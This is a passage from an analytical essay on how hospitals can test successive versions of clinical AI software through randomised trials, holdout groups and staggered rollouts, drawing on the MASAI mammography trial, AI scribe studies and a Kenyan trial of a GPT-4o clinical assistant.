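The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they had to rule out any larger rise in interval cancers. The upper limit was 18%, just inside the margin. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading causes more than about 280 extra interval cancers per million women screened, but it can't exclude an extra 100 or 200.

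MASAI only just passed. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit on the rise in interval cancers would have been about 21%. Reliably detecting a 20% rise in cancers this rare takes more than 200,000 women in each group, and MASAI had about 53,000. It passed because the AI group did somewhat better. If the two ways of reading had been equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of passing.

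The result also comes from version 1.7. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% for the new version and 45.0% for the old one.

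Although those totals are similar, the new version raised 23 of the 200 interval cancers to the top score and moved 24 below it. Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist would no longer have read the mammograms of the women whose scores dropped. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (31%, compared with 25%).

On this evidence, version 2.1 is probably at least as safe as the version in the trial. It ranks mammograms better overall, and there is no sign that it scores interval cancers worse on average. But the Norwegian study couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and its scans came from a different make of machine. Repeating MASAI for version 2.1 would give an answer in about 2031, if the new trial started now and took as long as the first.

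### The price of a small holdout group

A hospital could keep a randomised comparison going permanently instead of running a new trial for each version. The simplest way is to leave a small share of patients without the system. Most patients still get it, but the comparison needs more patients in total than an even split would, because the small group's death rate stays uncertain however many patients are in the large one. If a share f goes without the system, the total rises by a factor of about 1 ÷ [4f(1 − f)], which is 5.3 for a 5% holdout.

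The table applies this to a difference between death rates of 10% and 11% in the network, with 80% power. The times don't include the 90 days of follow-up.

| Share without alerts | Patients needed in total | Patients without alerts | Time to admit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29,500 | 14,750 | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 46,000 | 9,200 | 5.5 months |
| 5% | 155,000 | 7,800 | 19 months |
| 1% | 745,000 | 7,450 | 7.5 years |

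Shrinking the holdout from 20% to 1% reduces the number of people who go without alerts by less than 2,000 and delays the answer by seven years. The delay matters most if the system is harmful. If the alerts raise the death rate from 10% to 11%, they will have caused about 1,475 deaths with a 5% holdout by the time the network has enough patients, compared with about 150 with an even split. If the alerts instead lower the death rate by one percentage point, going without them leads to about 80 extra deaths with the 5% holdout and 150 with the even split. A small holdout is therefore a poor way to test a system not yet shown to be safe, but a reasonable way to keep monitoring one that has already proved useful.

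Even this network is too small to detect smaller effects. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point with a 5% holdout would take about 608,000 patients, or six years of admissions.

Holdout groups can also supply retraining data that the model's influence on treatment hasn't distorted. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large such a group should be. If it is too small, the next version will be inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, too many people go without the score. Under their assumptions, with the best group size, the total cost grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost. With the alternatives they consider, including never updating, the cost grows in proportion to the population.

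Their example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The calculation assumes that an accurate score helps patients. That assumption is reasonable when choosing how to retrain a useful score, but not when monitoring for harm. A group large enough for retraining may also be far too small to reveal a change in deaths.

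### Old version against new

If the network randomly assigns patients to the old version or the new one, no patient has to go without the system. But this only tests whether one version works better than the other. If the night team is cut, both versions do less good, and comparing them may not reveal the decline.

With an even split, each version would cover 12,500 patients in a quarter. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to about 11.1%. Detecting a rise to 10.5% would mean keeping both versions in use for 14 months, during which the maker would normally have released four more.

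One way round this is to keep half of the patients on a fixed version and give the others whichever version is current. The comparison then tests the policy of updating instead of any single update. If every update adds 0.05 percentage points to the death rate, the network would have an 80% chance of detecting the decline after about 11 updates, or nearly three years. A trend test takes about as long, but here an ageing population would affect both halves equally, so it couldn't be mistaken for harm from the software. Also, only half of the patients would be exposed to the decline. The maker would have to support the fixed version for all that time, and that version would slowly go out of date.

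Staggered introduction is easier to arrange, because hospitals rarely install an update on the same day anyway. The network could draw lots for the order, since the best-staffed hospitals might otherwise volunteer to go first. Five hospitals would switch immediately and five more every three weeks. Analysts could compare hospitals that have switched with those that haven't, and each hospital with its own earlier results. However, the comparison ends after nine weeks, when the last group switches. Only about 17,000 patients would arrive in that time, and detecting a one-point rise takes 29,500 even before allowing for differences between hospitals. Analysts would have to pool several updates to detect a harm of that size, and the result would be the updates' average effect.

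UW Health in Wisconsin used this design for an AI scribe, a program that drafts the doctor's notes from a recording of the appointment. Over 24 weeks, 66 clinicians received the scribe in random order (Rethinking Clinical Trials). Their documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day (Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). About 800 clinicians now use the scribe, and a dashboard tracks it (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout*). A dashboard can show whether documentation time rises again, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the scribe is the cause.

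### Rapid tests in hospitals

NYU Langone Health in New York runs randomised tests as part of its ordinary work. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) reports that a team costing less than $350,000 a year ran ten tests in the first year. One compared wordings of an electronic prompt about smoking over four weeks and 15,353 office visits. The most effective version told doctors they could bill for the counselling. Another found that phoning patients after they left hospital made no difference to how many needed acute care within 30 days.

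A result of "no difference" in a test of 3,267 patients does not rule out a small difference. If 15% of patients normally return, a test of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 3.5 percentage points or more. That is enough to decide whether phone calls are worth the money, but not to find slow harm.

The programme's first test also went wrong, because the hospital's software could assign versions of a vaccination alert to patients but not to nurses. Each nurse cared for many patients, so almost every nurse saw both versions. For the smoking prompt, the team randomised whole practices instead, which solves the problem but requires more patients.

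Horwitz and colleagues choose programmes with many events and quick outcomes that the hospital already records. They exclude tests of whether a clinical treatment is safe or effective, which they think belong in formal trials. Their method has since spread. The innovation centre of Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, now supports organisations that want to run rapid tests, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Early Results From CMMI’s Rapid Cycle Innovation Program*. Rapid-testing programmes give hospitals the means to randomise software versions, but nobody has yet used them to follow deaths over months.

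### Trials of language-model assistants

Tests of language models in clinics have mostly measured effects on staff. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Across 72,000 appointments, doctors who used one of the scribes, Nabla, cut their documentation time by nearly 10% compared with the control group, according to *24x7*. Comparing two products before choosing one is much like comparing two versions of the same product. The researchers call for longer studies that measure the quality of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

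*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of AI Consult in Kenya. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during an appointment and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The trial covered 16 clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomised 103 of these officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

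Treatment failed slightly more often with the assistant (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (95% interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic 1,088 patients had the assistant and 401 didn't, while at another 90 had it and 585 didn't. Randomisation balances groups only on average, and with 103 officers an imbalance could easily arise by chance.

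The adjustment also changes how much harm the trial can exclude. The adjusted estimate is reassuring, ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, while the raw counts are compatible with up to about seven more. The adjusted estimate is better because the clinics clearly differed, but it relies on a statistical model in a way that the result of a larger, better-balanced trial would not.

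Earlier studies of the same assistant looked at clinicians' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for OpenAI, compared visits with and without it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over about 40,000 visits. A separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records, and in 67 of those the advice reached the final notes. In the randomised trial, experts rated the notes and treatment plans as better with the assistant, but patients' outcomes did not clearly change. Fewer errors in the records may still help patients a little, but the trial was too small to tell. Agweyu and colleagues had designed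 it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

### Withholding a tool, or giving everyone an untested one

The main objection to a holdout group is that it denies some patients a tool their doctors believe in. If the network's alerts lower the death rate from 11% to 10%, a 5% holdout leads to about 50 more deaths a year. The patients in the holdout bear this risk, while better monitoring mostly benefits others. A nurse who knows that the software has detected a problem and that the alert is being withheld would have good reason to object.

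Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding a holdout can be the less ethical choice. A holdout limits the harm from missing or inaccurate predictions to one group of patients, while a badly updated score exposes everyone to it. Belief in a tool is weak evidence that it works, and few AI devices have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes. If an update raises the death rate by half a percentage point, giving it to everyone causes 125 extra deaths in a quarter, and giving it to half of the patients causes about 62.

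This argument is much stronger for comparing versions than for withholding the system. When nobody knows whether the new version is better, a patient assigned to the old one loses nothing that anyone can identify. If there were no trial, the hospital would probably have installed the update for everyone without asking them. It would be odd to demand more protection for patients when the hospital tests whether the update is safe than when it simply installs it.

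A holdout is easier to defend when a service can't reach everyone who is eligible. NYU's programme for patients who often used the emergency department could enrol only 7% of those eligible, so choosing them at random didn't reduce the number of places. If the network's response teams can't answer every alert, it could justify a holdout among the less urgent ones in the same way.

Consent practices vary widely. The Kenyan researchers obtained written consent from patients and clinical officers, and 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients declined. For MASAI, the Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Women learned about the trial from their screening invitations and could opt out at the visit, and 172 of 106,106 did. At NYU, neither patients nor clinicians could opt out, because the hospital's ethics board classed the tests as quality improvement with minimal risk. UCLA described its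 scribe trial as an operational project "not being done for research purposes", according to the registry entry on Syfrah.

Sweden's approach seems the best fit for comparing two authorised versions of a system. Patients are told what is happening, and so few opt out that the results still apply to nearly everyone. A holdout that hides alerts about a life-threatening condition is hard to describe as minimal risk, so it should have full ethical review and probably individual consent, which would be difficult to get on a ward where many patients are too ill to give it.

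### When a trial must stop

An independent committee usually monitors a trial's results and can recommend stopping it. The Kenyan trial's committee reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. A permanent comparison needs similar oversight, with rules set in advance and stricter limits to account for checking the data repeatedly. The network should stop hiding the alerts if they clearly save lives, and withdraw a new version if it clearly increases deaths.

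The British AgeX trial is a precedent for randomising without a fixed end. It tested one extra breast screening for women just below or above the usual age range. According to the University of Oxford, the trial had no set sample size, and randomisation could continue as long as substantial uncertainty remained, unless the monitoring committee advised otherwise. Between 2009 and 2020 it covered 2.8 million women in the younger group alone.

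MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022, four months before the first had completed two years of follow-up, so full interval cancer results couldn't have stopped enrolment. The researchers had to rely on an early measure, the number of cancers found among the first 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. A clearly lower rate with AI would have been a reason to stop, but the absence of one couldn't rule out a rise in interval cancers.

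If the network stops a holdout because the system works, it also loses the best way to notice if the system later stops working. It could then switch to comparing each new version with the one already shown to work, so that every patient gets a system supported by at least some evidence.

### When clinicians learn from the system

Staff who care for both groups can carry what they learn from one to the other. Suppose the alerts cut the death rate from 11% to 10%, and nurses who see them get better at recognising deterioration in patients whose alerts are hidden. If this lowers the holdout group's death rate to 10.5%, the measured benefit is half the true one, and detecting it takes about four times as many patients.

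Reliance on the software makes it look better than it is. If nurses check patients less carefully because they expect an alert, more people in the holdout group will die, and the software will be compared with a ward that has come to depend on it. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the same concern about doctors who had got used to AI, although it couldn't establish the cause.

In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If the software's marks taught them to see more cancers, or made them less careful when reading without it, the results for ordinary double reading would have changed too.

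Randomising clinicians reduces the assistant's influence on the control group but doesn't remove it. The Kenyan officers worked in separate rooms, but they shared clinics and could discuss cases, and an error in the records system briefly gave some of the control group access to the assistant. Randomising whole hospitals would keep the groups further apart, but the network has too few hospitals for such a trial to detect even a one-point rise in deaths.
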